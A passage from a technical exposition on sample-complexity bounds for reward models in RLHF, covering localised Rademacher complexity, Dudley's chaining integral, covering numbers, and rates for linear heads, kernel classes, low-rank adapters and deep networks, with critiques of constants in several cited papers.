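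Here the comparison of upper bounds reflects the actual errors, though such comparisons don't always. When all the true probabilities are near one half, the general model's standard error for a given pair is √(K/2) times the reward model's, or about 7 times at K = 100. Parameter counts give a consistent result. The general model has K(K − 1)/2 free parameters and the reward model has K − 1, so the ratio of their excess risks is K/2, the square of the ratio of standard errors.

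Strong cycles can justify the larger estimation error of a general preference model. Suppose that each of 101 responses beats 50 of the others with probability 0.6 and loses to the other 50 with the same probability. The closest reward model predicts 0.5 for every pair, which leaves its expected loss 0.020 above the minimum however much data it has. Well-specified maximum likelihood has an expected excess risk of about d/(2n), where d is the number of free parameters and n is the number of comparisons. The general model therefore needs about 123,000 comparisons on this single prompt, or 24 per pair, to match the reward model's expected loss. Preference datasets usually have far fewer labels per pair, so an unrestricted general model would have a higher expected loss than the reward model unless the cycles were much stronger.

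Practical preference models share information between pairs, which lowers the price. One way is to give each response two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and set

f(x,a,a′) = u₁(a)u₂(a′) − u₂(a)u₁(a′).

Placing three responses at equal angles on a circle then reproduces the cycle in which each beats the next with probability two thirds. Such a model has about twice as many parameters as a reward, rather than K/2 times as many. But the sum of two such functions generally doesn't have the same form, so the class is no longer convex. Its fast rate then depends, again, on how closely the class approximates the best model.

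A general preference model also gives the policy no single score to maximise. Methods such as Nash Learning from Human Feedback instead train the policy as a player in a game, seeking an equilibrium where no other policy's responses are preferred to its own more than half the time.

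## Bounding the local complexity by chaining

Besides the variance constant B, the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues requires a function ψ(r) that upper-bounds the Rademacher average of the members of G within mean squared distance r of g°. To find ψ, we replace the class with a finite set of representatives, for which the bound is elementary, and repeat the replacement at finer and finer scales. We set B = 1 below except in formulas where B appears explicitly.

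### A finite class

Take N functions f whose mean square on the records is at most r. Then

E max (1/n) Σ ξᵢf(Zᵢ) ≤ √(2r log N/n).

Lei, Ding and Bi (2015), in *Local Rademacher Complexity Bounds based on Covering Numbers*, quote this as Massart's lemma. To prove it, let X be the correlation of one function with the signs, and let λ > 0. The average of exp(λX) over the signs is a product of hyperbolic cosines, and since cosh(u) ≤ exp(u²/2), it is at most exp(λ²r/(2n)). The exponential of the largest λX is at most the sum of all N exponentials, so its average is at most N·exp(λ²r/(2n)). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ bounds the expected maximum by log N/λ + λr/(2n), and choosing λ = √(2n log N/r) gives the result.

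With N = 1,000 candidates and n = 10,000 comparisons, the bound is 0.037 at r = 1 and 0.0037 at r = 0.01. The bound is already a sub-root function of r, and its fixed point is 2 log N/n, or 0.0014.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives a bound of the same order for maximum likelihood over N candidate rewards with scores between 0 and 1. It states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared errors in the n reward differences add up to at most 2e·log(N/δ), but the constant should be about 30. The proof first bounds the squared errors in the preference probabilities and then converts them to errors in reward using σ′ ≥ 1/(2e), which gives a factor of (2e)² instead of 2e. For N = 1,000, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this bounds the average squared error by 0.03, compared with 0.005 under the stated constant.

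### Why one cover is not enough

For an infinite class, let the distance between two functions be the root-mean-square difference of their values on the records. Let N(ε) be the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the class, so that log N(ε) is its metric entropy. Moving each function to the centre of its ball changes its correlation with the signs by at most ε, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the centres also have mean square at most r, the finite-class bound gives

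R ≤ ε + √(2r log N(ε)/n).

Suppose log N(ε) = 1/ε, r = 1 and n = 100,000. Ignoring constants, the best choice is ε = n^(−1/3), and the bound is about 0.02. That is worse than the 1/√n ≈ 0.003 that a global argument should give. The first term is too large because we get it by assuming that the small remainder, the function minus its centre, matches the signs perfectly. The remainders also form a class, so we can cover them too.

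### Dudley's integral

Chaining repeats the replacement at scales that halve each time.

1. Start at ε₀ = √r. One ball around the zero function covers everything, because we measure each candidate by its difference from g°. Then set ε₁ = √r/2, ε₂ = √r/4 and so on, and let πₖ(f) be the centre nearest to f at scale εₖ.
2. Write f as a chain of links πₖ(f) − πₖ₋₁(f), plus the remainder f − π_K(f) after the last scale.
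3. By the triangle inequality, a link at level k has length at most εₖ + εₖ₋₁ = 3εₖ. There are at most N(εₖ)² different links, so the finite-class bound for level k is 6εₖ√(log N(εₖ)/n).
4. Add the levels. Each εₖ is twice the gap between εₖ and εₖ₊₁, and everywhere in that gap the entropy is at least log N(εₖ). The sum is therefore at most 12/√n times the integral of √(log N(ε)).
5. The remainder adds at most ε_K.

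If the chain stops just before the scales fall below a chosen α, the result is

R ≤ 4α + (12/√n) ∫ √(log N(ε)) dε, with ε running from α to √r.

Liang and colleagues use these constants, as does *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026). With α = 0 the formula is Dudley's entropy integral (1967). *Hastings' additivity counterexample via Dvoretzky's theorem* (2010) contains a short proof with the same halving scales, for use in quantum information theory.

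Localisation changes only the upper limit of the integral, which is √r for the ball instead of the full radius of the class. The resulting ψ is sub-root because the integral divided by √r is the average of √(log N(ε)) over [0, √r], and this average cannot increase with r, since a coarser cover never needs more balls.

The ball in the theorem contains functions with Pf² ≤ r, which is a condition on new comparisons, but the covers measure distance on the n records. Bartlett and colleagues relate the two with their concentration inequality. Suppose |f| ≤ b and r is at least 10b times the local Rademacher average plus 11b²·log(1/δ)/n. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f with Pf² ≤ r satisfies Pₙf² ≤ 2r. The upper limit of the integral therefore rises from √r to √(2r), which changes only constants.

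Lei and colleagues give a bound that needs no such condition on r. For any ε, the local Rademacher average is at most

2R(ε) + 8b·log N(ε/2)/n + √(2r·log N(ε/2)/n),

where R(ε) is the Rademacher average of differences between members that lie within ε of each other on the records, and N is the largest covering number over all samples. The proof starts from the fact that the mean square on the records can exceed r, but the expected excess is at most 4b times the local average itself. The local average then appears on both sides of an inequality, which is quadratic and easy to solve. For a fixed ε the bound is a constant plus a multiple of √r, so it is sub-root. Some earlier bounds by Mendelson contained log(1/r), which grows without limit as r shrinks, and users had to pass to the star hull before they could apply the theorem.

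### From entropy to a rate

Suppose log N(ε) grows like ε^(−p) with p < 2. For smooth functions, van der Laan gives p as the number of input variables divided by the number of derivatives. The square root of the entropy is ε^(−p/2), and its integral from 0 to √r is r^((2−p)/4)/(1 − p/2). Hence

ψ(r) is of order r^((2−p)/4)/√n.

Setting ψ(r) = r gives r^((2+p)/4) = 1/√n, so

r* is of order n^(−2/(2+p)).

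For p = 1 and n = 100,000, this is 0.0005, compared with 0.003 for the global bound. Including the constant 12 raises these to 0.032 and 0.076, which removes much of the local bound's advantage at this sample size. Restoring B multiplies the bound on the excess risk by B^((2−p)/(2+p)), which for p = 1 is the factor B^(1/3) found earlier for the rate n^(−2/3).

Liang and colleagues point to a shortcut that skips the integral, which is to find the scale ε where

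log N(ε)/n ≈ ε².

With entropy ε^(−p), the solution is ε = n^(−1/(2+p)), so r* = ε² = n^(−2/(2+p)). About exp(n·r*) candidates differ from one another by more than √r*, and the data are just sufficient to distinguish that many. The shortcut is also a good check on a published rate. Theorem 5 of Lei and colleagues, for example, gives the exponent as p/(p+2), which would mean that richer classes are easier to learn, but their proof gives 2/(p+2).

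The same covers also bound the offset Rademacher complexity. Liang and colleagues cover the class once at a scale γ, which adds a multiple of log N(γ)/n to the bound, and chain only from γ downwards. For p = 1, the covering and chaining terms are of order 1/(γn) and √(γ/n). Setting γ = n^(−1/3) balances them at n^(−2/3), so the star algorithm attains this rate even when the class is not convex.

A better chaining argument could not improve the exponent for p < 2. *Empirical entropy, minimax regret and minimax risk* (2013) shows for regression that n^(−2/(2+p)) is the best worst-case rate of any method, whether or not the model is well specified. The sequence of cover, integral and fixed point is still used, for example in *Minimax-Optimal Predictive Flow Matching under Distribution Drift* (2026), which applies it to independent records whose distribution changes over time.

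### When the integral diverges

Each level of the chain contributes about ε·√(log N(ε))/√n = ε^(1−p/2)/√n. For p = 1, halving ε multiplies this by 0.71, so the coarsest levels, which localisation removes, dominate. For p = 2, every level contributes equally. For p = 4, halving ε doubles the contribution, so the finest levels dominate and the integral down to zero is infinite.

We then have to stop the chain at a positive α. For p > 2 the truncated bound is of order

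α + α^(1−p/2)/√n,

which is smallest at α = n^(−1/p), where both terms are n^(−1/p). The radius r has dropped out. Even a small ball around g° contains nearly all the fine-scale variation of the full class, so ψ is almost flat and the local bound is no better than the global one. At p = 2 the bound is 1/√n with an extra logarithmic factor.

The table ignores constants and takes n = 100,000.

| Entropy exponent p | ψ(r) | Global bound | Local bound r* |
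|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | r^(3/8)/√n | 0.003 | n^(−4/5) = 0.0001 |
| 1 | r^(1/4)/√n | 0.003 | n^(−2/3) = 0.0005 |
| 3/2 | r^(1/8)/√n | 0.003 | n^(−4/7) = 0.0014 |
| 3 | n^(−1/3) | 0.02 | n^(−1/3) = 0.02 |
| 4 | n^(−1/4) | 0.06 | n^(−1/4) = 0.06 |

The condition p > 2 is easy to meet. If we assume only that a reward has one bounded derivative in each of three features, p is already 3.

If the problem is well specified, the rate n^(−1/p) can be due to minimising over the full class rather than to a limit in the data. Suppose we instead minimise over the centres of a fixed cover at scale ε. The risk is quadratic near the true reward, so the nearest centre has an excess risk of order ε². Choosing among the centres adds about log N(ε)/n, as for any finite class. The two terms balance at n^(−2/(2+p)), which for p = 4 is 0.02 instead of 0.06. Minimising over the full class does worse because the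 minimiser can fit noise using variation finer than ε. The cover is only a theoretical device, since it has about e^2,154 members in this example.

*On the Minimal Error of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2021) sets out the same division for regression. Birgé and Massart showed in 1993 that empirical risk minimisation attains the best worst-case rate for p < 2, but it may not for p > 2. When no candidate fits the true preferences, restricting the search helps less, because the risk of a nearby centre can exceed the minimum by an amount proportional to ε instead of ε². *Empirical entropy, minimax regret and minimax risk* shows that for p > 2 the best possible rate in that case is in general slower than when the model is well specified.

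### From covers of rewards to covers of differences

Published entropy bounds usually concern functions of a single input, such as the reward s(x,a), but the theorem needs covers of G.

The simplest conversion uses the triangle inequality. Let s and t be two rewards whose root-mean-square distance over all 2n responses in the data is ε. Their differences satisfy

|[s(x,a) − s(x,a′)] − [t(x,a) − t(x,a′)]| ≤ |s(x,a) − t(x,a)| + |s(x,a′) − t(x,a′)|.

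Squaring and averaging over the n comparisons shows that the two members of G lie within 2ε of each other. A cover of the rewards at scale ε therefore gives a cover of G at scale 2ε with the same number of balls. The entropy does not double because the same reward scores both responses, whereas general results for differences of two functions double it to let the functions vary separately. The logistic loss is 1-Lipschitz, so the cover of G also covers the losses at the same scale.

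This conversion is valid but can be very loose, because a cover of the rewards must also cover the terms that depend only on the prompt. Suppose every candidate has the form s(x,a) = u(x) + v(x,a), where the functions u have entropy exponent 3 and the functions v have exponent 1. The rewards then have exponent 3, which gives a bound of 0.02 at n = 100,000. The u terms cancel in G, so the exponent there is 1 and the bound is 0.0005.

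There is an exact formula when both responses are independent draws from one policy. Let h = s − t be the difference between two rewards, and let g and g′ be the corresponding members of G. Given the prompt, h(x,a) and h(x,a′) are independent with the same distribution, so their difference has mean zero and twice the variance of either. Averaging over prompts gives

‖g − g′‖² = 2·E Var(s − t | x).

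The distance thus depends only on how the difference between the two rewards varies among responses to the same prompt. Suppose h varies with a standard deviation of 1 from prompt to prompt, but only 0.1 among responses to one prompt. The triangle inequality bounds the distance by 2.0, but the distance is 0.14.

We can subtract from each reward its mean over the policy's responses to the prompt and then cover the centred rewards. Distances in G are exactly √2 times the distances between centred rewards, so a cover of the centred rewards at scale ε gives a cover of G at scale √2·ε. If the two responses come independently from different policies, the squared distance is the sum of the two variances of h plus the squared gap between its two means, averaged over prompts. If the responses are positively dependent, for instance because one is an edit of the other, we also subtract twice the covariance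 between the values of h on the two responses. Rewards that differ on unrelated responses may then give almost the same function on the comparisons.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* calls this distance the margin semi-norm. It is only a semi-norm because two rewards that differ by a term that depends only on the prompt have distance zero. Swapping the two responses doesn't change the distance, so the order in which a dataset stores winner and loser doesn't affect the covers.

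### What generic chaining adds

Dudley's argument takes the worst function separately at every scale and adds the results. But the function farthest from the coarse cover need not be the one farthest from the fine cover. Let Tₖ be a set of at most 2^(2^k) functions, and let d(f,Tₖ) be the distance from f to the nearest of them. Up to constants and the factor 1/√n, the two bounds are

- Dudley: Σ 2^(k/2)·sup d(f,Tₖ), with the supremum inside the sum;
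- generic chaining: sup Σ 2^(k/2)·d(f,Tₖ), with the supremum outside.

In both cases we choose the sets Tₖ to make the bound as small as possible. *Chaining, Interpolation, and Convexity II* (2016) presents Dudley's inequality as the most naive bound on the generic one, and says it is widely used because it is easy to compute. If Gaussian variables replace the random signs, the generic bound is within a constant factor of the true value for every class. According to *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024* (2024), Fernique apparently conjectured such a result as early as 1974. Talagrand proved it in terms of "majorizing measures" and around 2000 replaced these with the combinatorial form above.

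For entropy ε^(−p) with p < 2, generic chaining changes the bound from Dudley's entropy integral only by constants, because a few coarse levels make up most of the sum. The two bounds differ by more than constants when many levels contribute about equally, which happens near p = 2.

Dudley's integral can overestimate the Rademacher average, and ellipsoids are the standard example. Take a linear reward with a weight vector of length at most 1 and m uncorrelated feature differences with standard deviations 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its Rademacher average is at most the square root of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, divided by √n. For a million features this is 3.8/√n. *Simple and Sharp Generalization Bounds via Lifting* (2025) notes that Dudley's integral for an ellipsoid is of the order of a sum over the axes numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Here each of these axes contributes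 1/√n, so the sum for a million features is 20/√n. The Rademacher average grows like √(log m), while Dudley's integral grows like log m. *Chaining, Interpolation, and Convexity* (2015) shows that with infinitely many features and slightly shorter axes, of length 1/(√k·log k), Dudley's integral is infinite even though the Rademacher average is finite.

The lifting paper replaces covers with the rate-distortion integral, a quantity from information theory, and recovers the sharp bound for ellipsoids. It also measures how much Dudley's integral overestimates the true value for functions of smoothness β, where p = 1/β. As β falls towards ½, Dudley's integral grows like 1/(2β − 1), while the true value grows like 1/√(2β − 1). At β = 0.55, these factors are 10 and about 3.2.

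A reward that is a weighted average of m fixed scoring rules is another such case. *Generic chaining and the l1-penalty* (2012) finds that Dudley's bound for classes of this shape has a redundant factor log n, which is 11.5 at n = 100,000. The finite-class bound √(2 log m/n) avoids this factor. It applies directly because, for any pattern of signs, one of the m rules correlates with the signs at least as well as every weighted average does.

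Many published bounds contain a logarithm for a simpler reason: the proof covers the whole class instead of the ball. With d parameters, a cover of the whole class has about (1/ε)^d members, and the fixed point is of order d·log(n/d)/n. In the linear case, a cover of only the ball of radius √r needs at most (1 + 2√r/ε)^d members. The integral is then proportional to √(dr), and the logarithm disappears. However, the chaining bound is still about 16 times the value of exactly √(dr/n) that the direct calculation gave for linear rewards. The fixed point scales with the square of this factor, so it is about 260 times too large. Chaining is therefore best kept for classes where no direct calculation is available.

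### Common errors

Dudley's bound needs distances on the sampled records. The ball in the theorem uses distances under the population distribution, but the bound can fail if we use those for the cover. For example, a model that memorises might produce any function that equals 1 on some finite list of comparisons and 0 elsewhere. If no comparison ever recurs exactly, all these functions are at population distance zero from each other, so a single ball covers them. Yet on any sample, one of them equals 1 exactly where the random sign is positive, so the Rademacher average is ½ for every n. Instead of distances on the actual records, we can safely use the largest covering number over all possible samples or a cover in the supremum norm. A cover of the network's weights also works if we multiply its scale by the amount that a unit change in the weights can change a reward difference.

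The smaller constants in Theorem 3.3 require the complexity of the star hull, not just of the class itself, as does van der Laan's critical-radius theorem. The star hull adds little for rich classes. With p = 1 and n = 100,000, the entropy at the critical scale is 46, and the star hull adds about 4.5. For small classes, the added term can be the larger one. With 1,000 candidates and the same n, (log N)/n is 0.00007, while van der Laan's general corollary adds log(eMn)/n, which is 0.00013 at M = 2. A proof can skip the star hull if its ψ is already sub-root, as Dudley's integral is, but it must then use the constant 704.

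Some proofs localise the reward instead of its difference, defining the ball by P(s − s°)² ≤ r, where s° is a reward that produces g°. A small excess risk does not place the fitted reward in such a ball. Adding 5 to every score of s° leaves all preference probabilities unchanged, so the excess risk is still zero, but the squared distance from s° is 25. No finite B satisfies the variance condition with this distance. Centring all scores to have overall mean zero does not repair the proof, because a different constant can be added for each prompt without changing the preference probabilities. The proof has to use reward differences, or rewards centred within each prompt.

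## Rates for the reward classes used in practice

A reward model can predict new comparisons only if what it learns from some responses applies to others. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward data with a public chatbot ranking in which people compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times. With that many comparisons, each model can have its own free score. In reward data, a response usually appears in only one comparison, so giving each response a free score would leave one unknown score difference for every label. Reward models therefore compute scores from features that many responses share, and the rate depends on how rich a class of functions they fit to those features.

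### A linear head on frozen features

The smallest reward class in common use comes from training one linear layer on top of a frozen language model. The features φ(x,a) are the d numbers in the model's last hidden layer, and the reward difference is g = w·z, where w is the vector of trained weights and z = φ(x,a) − φ(x,a′).

Suppose d = 4,096, n = 100,000, and the feature vectors have length at most 1. Let the class contain every weight vector of length at most W = 1 that keeps |g| ≤ 1 on all comparisons. This class is convex, so the variance constant is B = 2/σ′(1) ≈ 10 even if no reward fits the preferences.

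The local average is at most √(dr/n), as before, so ψ(r) = B√(dr/n) and r* = B²d/n, which is 4.2 here. Two members of the class differ by at most 2 on any comparison, so their mean squared distance is at most 4. The ball of radius r* therefore contains the whole class, and localisation does not help at this sample size. Corollary 5.3 multiplies r*/B by 705, which bounds the excess risk by about 290. This bound is useless because a reward of zero everywhere, equivalent to a coin flip, has an expected loss of only log 2 ≈ 0.69.

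Two other calculations give much smaller numbers. If the problem is well specified, the expected excess risk of maximum likelihood is approximately d/(2n) for large n, or 0.020 here. If no weight vector fits the preferences, the limit can be larger, but by a factor of at most e^M (2.7 for M = 1), provided g° is not on the boundary of the class. This bound holds because the squared slope of the loss, averaged over labels, is at most e^M times the curvature.

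The global bound does not depend on d. Feature differences have length at most 2, so the expected excess risk is at most 2R(G) ≤ 4W/√n, or 0.013. This bound equals d/(2n) at n = d²/(64W²), about 262,000 comparisons. With fewer comparisons, limiting the length of w gives a better guarantee than the number of features does, but the excess risk is then relative to the best weight vector within that limit.

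### The direct maximum-likelihood bound

For linear rewards we can also skip the general theorem. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is linear in known features. Their bound, which they credit to earlier work on dueling bandits and reinforcement learning, holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

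‖ŵ − w°‖_Σ ≤ C√((d + log(1/δ))/n).

Here ŵ is the fitted weight vector, w° is the true one, and Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the records. Squaring the left-hand side gives the mean squared error of the reward differences on the sampled comparisons, so the bound on that error is of order d/n, the same rate as the fixed point gives.

A short derivation gives the rate with a constant. For record i, let the label noise eᵢ be the label (1 if the person preferred a, 0 otherwise) minus the true probability of preferring a. It has mean zero and variance at most ¼. Let D² be the mean squared error of the reward differences on the records, and let E be the excess risk on the same comparisons, averaged over new labels.

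1. Because ŵ has the lowest average loss, E is at most the average of eᵢ·(zᵢ·(ŵ − w°)).
2. That average is at most D·S, where S is the largest correlation of the noise with any linear function whose mean square on the records is 1. The expected value of S² is at most d/(4n).
3. By the curvature of the loss, E ≥ (σ′(M)/2)·D².

Together these give E ≤ S·√(2E/σ′(M)), so E ≤ 2S²/σ′(M). The expected value of E is then at most

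d/(2σ′(M)n) = Bd/(4n).

In the example this is 0.10, which is within a factor of about five of the asymptotic value and about 2,800 times smaller than the bound from Corollary 5.3, although both bounds are proportional to Bd/n. The improvement comes from linearity, which gives the supremum in step 2 an exact formula, so the proof needs neither peeling nor a concentration inequality for a whole class.

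The derivation covers only the comparisons in the sample. Extending it to new comparisons requires Σ to be close to its expected value. For Gaussian features with n = 24d, as here, the sample mean square of any linear function of the features lies between roughly 0.64 and 1.45 times its expected value, so the squared reward error on new comparisons is at most about 1.6 times the error on the sample. Features that are large on only a few records can make this ratio much larger.

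Zhu and colleagues also point out that the InstructGPT team kept training the features while fitting the reward. The bound applies only if the features are fixed before anyone looks at the comparisons.

### Kernel classes and the spectrum of the features

The bound based on the number of features weights every direction of the hidden layer equally, and the norm-based bound does not account for directions. Bartlett and colleagues use a bound for kernel methods that combines these two approaches.

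Choose coordinates in which the components of z are uncorrelated, and let λ_j be the mean square of component j, with the largest first. Let the weight vectors have length at most ½, so that any two of them differ by a vector u of length at most 1. The mean squared distance between the two reward differences is Σ λ_j u_j². In the ball of radius r we therefore have both Σ u_j² ≤ 1 and Σ λ_j u_j²/r ≤ 1. Adding the two gives

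Σ u_j²·max(1, λ_j/r) ≤ 2.

Averaging the vectors z over the records with random signs gives a vector whose component j has mean square λ_j/n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected largest correlation between this vector and u is at most

ψ(r) = √((2/n)·Σ min(r, λ_j)).

If r is below all d eigenvalues λ_j, the sum equals dr and the fixed point is 2d/n, the rate for a linear head. If r is above all of them, the sum is the total variance and ψ is constant, as in the global bound. If r is between the smallest and largest eigenvalues, each direction with λ_j above r contributes r to the sum, and each of the others contributes its variance λ_j.

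The next table takes B = 1 and n = 100,000. The first two rows have 4,096 features.

| Eigenvalues λ_j | Number above r* | Local bound r* | Global value of ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| all equal to 1/4,096 | 0 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |
| 1/(4j) | 47 | 0.0052 | 0.0067 |
| 1/j² | 29 | 0.0012 | 0.0057 |
| e^(−j) | 8 | 0.0002 | 0.0034 |

For λ_j = 1/j², the sum is about 2√r, so r* = (4/n)^(2/3). 29 directions have eigenvalues above r*, and the tail contributes about as much again, so the class behaves as if it had about 58 features. In general, λ_j = j^(−q) with q > 1 gives a rate of n^(−q/(q+1)). If all the eigenvalues are equal, localisation doesn't help until n reaches 2d², or 34 million comparisons. The earlier crossing at d²/64 is also proportional to d², but its constant is much smaller because it came from comparing the actual asymptotic risk with a bound.

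Unregularised maximum likelihood doesn't benefit from a favourable spectrum. Rescaling a feature doesn't change the fitted model's predictions, so the expected excess risk stays near d/(2n) whatever the eigenvalues are. To benefit from the spectrum, the fit has to limit the length of w, directly or through a penalty such as weight decay.

The rate depends on the spectrum of the feature differences between the two responses in each comparison. Directions that encode only the topic of the prompt cancel in these differences, even if they account for most of the variation in the hidden layer, so a developer who computes the spectrum from single responses could get the wrong rate.

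A kernel method uses a similarity function k between responses instead of an explicit list of features, and the number of implied features can be infinite. For comparison data, the similarity between the pairs (a,a′) and (b,b′) is

k(a,b) − k(a,b′) − k(a′,b) + k(a′,b′),

where each response comes with its prompt. The formula for ψ then applies with the eigenvalues of this pairwise kernel.

The improvement from 0.0057 to 0.0012 disappears when the proven constants are included. With B ≈ 10, a factor of B^(1/3) raises the local bound to 0.0025, and the constant 705 raises it to 1.8. When the deviation terms at δ = 0.05 are also included, the local bound falls below the global one only at about 10^18 comparisons. With the star-hull constant of about 7, it would fall below at about 10^6 comparisons.

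### Low-rank adapters

Many developers adjust the language model itself using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They freeze a pretrained d × d weight matrix W₀ and add a product UV, where U has k columns and V has k rows. The sum W₀ + UV has 2kd − k² free parameters instead of d². With d = 4,096 and rank k = 8, this is about 65,000 instead of 17 million.

*Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* gives an excess risk bound of order kd·log n/n for one adapted matrix. The proof covers the set of rank-k matrices, applies Dudley's entropy integral, and solves for the fixed point. In the paper's example, k = 8, d = 4,096 and n = 10,000, so kd/n is about 3.3. At n = 100,000 it is 0.33, which is also the number of free parameters divided by 2n. The constant in the proven bound is 32,768 times a squared ratio of Lipschitz constants to curvature. Even if that ratio were 1, the bound at 100,000 comparisons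 would exceed 10,000.

Four assumptions lie behind the result, and a reward model would meet some of them more easily than others.

- The loss must be bounded and Lipschitz. The logistic loss satisfies this once |g| ≤ M.
- The inputs must be bounded, and the layers above the adapted matrix must be Lipschitz. This is plausible, but for a deep network the Lipschitz constant can be very large, and it enters the bound to the fourth power.
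- The best adaptation of any rank must have rank at most k. A developer can partly check this by raising k and seeing whether the held-out loss keeps falling.
- Near the best adaptation, the excess risk must grow at least in proportion to the squared distance between the weight matrices. A reward model can easily fail this one.

To see the last problem, suppose the score is v·(W₀ + UV)h, where h is the input to the layer and v is a fixed vector. The score depends on the adapter only through the d numbers in vᵀUV. Any change to UV that preserves these numbers also preserves every reward, so the excess risk is flat in most directions.

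The rate can hold without this assumption. If the problem is well specified, the curvature of the logistic loss gives the variance condition directly for reward differences, with B = 2/σ′(M). Distances between weight matrices are then needed only for the cover. Covering the whole class gives an entropy of order kd·log(1/ε), and the fixed point is of order B²kd·log n/n. This bound is loose in the flat example, because a linear class with d parameters contains all the rewards.

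The printed proof has two further gaps. First, it needs the class to be star-shaped around the best adaptation, but it only shows this around the pretrained weights, by noting that shrinking UV keeps its rank at most k. Moving towards the best adaptation can leave the class, because a mixture of two rank-k corrections can have rank 2k. Taking the star hull fixes this and adds only a logarithmic term to the entropy. Second, the proof omits B from the deviation term in the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues. Fixing both gaps changes the constants but not the order kd·log n/n for fixed B.

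The paper's lower bound of order kd/n is for linear regression with Gaussian matrices as inputs, and it does not carry over to a scalar reward with flat directions. The bound as stated also uses the adapter's rank k even when the true correction has a lower rank k₀. This conflicts with the paper's own result that a nuclear-norm penalty, which favours low-rank matrices, achieves k₀d/n up to logarithmic factors, so the lower bound can hold only with k₀ in place of k.

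The experiments do not establish the predicted dependence on rank. The author fine-tuned small language models on 500 labelled examples for sentiment and paraphrase tasks. For RoBERTa on sentiment, the validation loss rose from 0.27 at rank 32 to 0.64 at rank 128, and accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. An unstable learning rate at high rank could explain this sudden deterioration equally well. For DistilBERT, also on sentiment, the loss stayed between 0.385 and 0.403 from rank 1 to rank 64, while a term proportional to rank would have grown 64-fold. At rank 8, kd/n is about 12 for each adapted DistilBERT matrix, more than 30 times the validation loss.

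Parameter counts are even less informative for adapters of realistic size. A rank-8 adapter on two matrices in each of 32 layers has about 4.2 million parameters. With n = 100,000 comparisons, the number of parameters divided by 2n is 21, which is larger than any possible excess risk at M = 1.

A spectral calculation can give a tighter bound if the adapter changes the model only slightly. The reward is then nearly linear in the weight changes, with the gradient of the score as its feature vector. The formula for ψ applies with the eigenvalues of the gradient differences, and if only a few of these are large, the bound can be small regardless of the number of parameters. This requires limiting the size of the weight changes and separately bounding the error of the linear approximation.

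Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also linearise around the learned parameters. They object that existing bounds are uncomputable when the complexity of the reward class is unknown, and they bound the error in the parameters without restricting that complexity. This result helps find the parameters that the data determine. Bounding the loss on new comparisons still requires some limit on the class, because a model that can memorise every record may fit them all without being able to predict new ones.

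### Deep networks and the missing square

For deep networks we have to choose the size of the class as well as bound its complexity. A larger network approximates the true reward better but is harder to estimate. Luo and colleagues analyse fully connected networks when the true reward is a smooth function of d inputs, with smoothness β (roughly the number of bounded derivatives). They assume a finite set of responses, and their bound grows with the square root of the number of responses.

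The excess risk over the true reward can be split into two parts. The first is twice the largest gap, over all networks in the class, between average loss on the sample and expected loss. This gap is bounded by applying Hoeffding's inequality at each centre of a cover of the class, so the bound is global. The second part is the excess risk of the best network in the class.

Let q be the depth of the network times its number of parameters. Up to logarithms, q is the entropy of the class. For networks of fixed width, q grows like the square of the depth, and the approximation error in the reward is of order q^(−β/d). The two parts of the bound are then of order

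√(q/n) and q^(−β/d).

Setting q = n^(d/(d+2β)) balances the two terms at n^(−β/(d+2β)). For β = 2, d = 8 and n = 1,000,000 comparisons, q is 10,000 and both terms are 0.1.

Both terms are larger than they need to be. The problem is well specified, so the gradient of the risk is zero at the true reward. Since the curvature of the logistic loss is at most ¼, a network whose reward differences have mean squared error a² has an excess risk of at most a²/8. The approximation term is therefore of order q^(−2β/d). Luo and colleagues instead use the maximum slope of the loss, which makes the term proportional to a.

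Localisation squares the other term. Let E be the excess risk of the fitted network over the true reward, and let A be that of the best network in the class. The argument needs three facts:

1. By the basic inequality, E is at most A plus the sampling error of the loss difference between the two networks.
2. If the two networks have mean squared distance v, the sampling error is of order √(vq/n) + q/n. This is the local bound for a class with entropy q, ignoring logarithms.
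3. The variance condition holds between any network and the true reward, so v ≤ 2B(E + A).

Substituting the third fact into the second gives E ≤ A + √(2B(E + A)q/n) + q/n, up to constants. Solving for E gives

E of order A + Bq/n.

This step does not require the class of networks to be convex, because we measure distances from the true reward. The two terms are now q^(−2β/d) and q/n. The same choice of q balances them at n^(−2β/(d+2β)), which is 0.01 in the example.

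The table shows the effect of each improvement separately. Each row uses the best network size for its two terms, with β = 2, d = 8 and n = 1,000,000, and omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Sampling term | Approximation term | Rate | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(q/n) | q^(−β/d) | n^(−β/(d+2β)) | 0.10 |
| q/n | q^(−β/d) | n^(−β/(d+β)) | 0.063 |
| √(q/n) | q^(−2β/d) | n^(−2β/(d+4β)) | 0.032 |
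| q/n | q^(−2β/d) | n^(−2β/(d+2β)) | 0.010 |

When d is larger than 2β, squaring only the approximation term improves the rate more than localising only the sampling term. A proof that localises the sampling term but keeps a Lipschitz bound for the approximation term therefore misses much of the possible improvement.

With p = d/β = 4, the final rate is the best worst-case rate from the previous section. Minimising over the whole class of smooth functions would give only n^(−1/4), or 0.03. The faster rate therefore depends on keeping q near 10,000, which is a tiny network by current standards.

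None of these values is a usable guarantee. The theorem of Luo and colleagues multiplies the rate by further constants and by (⌊β⌋+1)⁴·d^(⌊β⌋+1)·(log n)², which is about 8 million in the example. The input dimension is a more basic obstacle. If the inputs are 4,096 hidden features and β = 2, the improved exponent is 4/4,100, so a million comparisons reduce the bound by only 1.3%. A deep-network rate is informative only if the reward depends on a few directions or is much smoother than β = 2, and if the theorem explicitly uses that structure.

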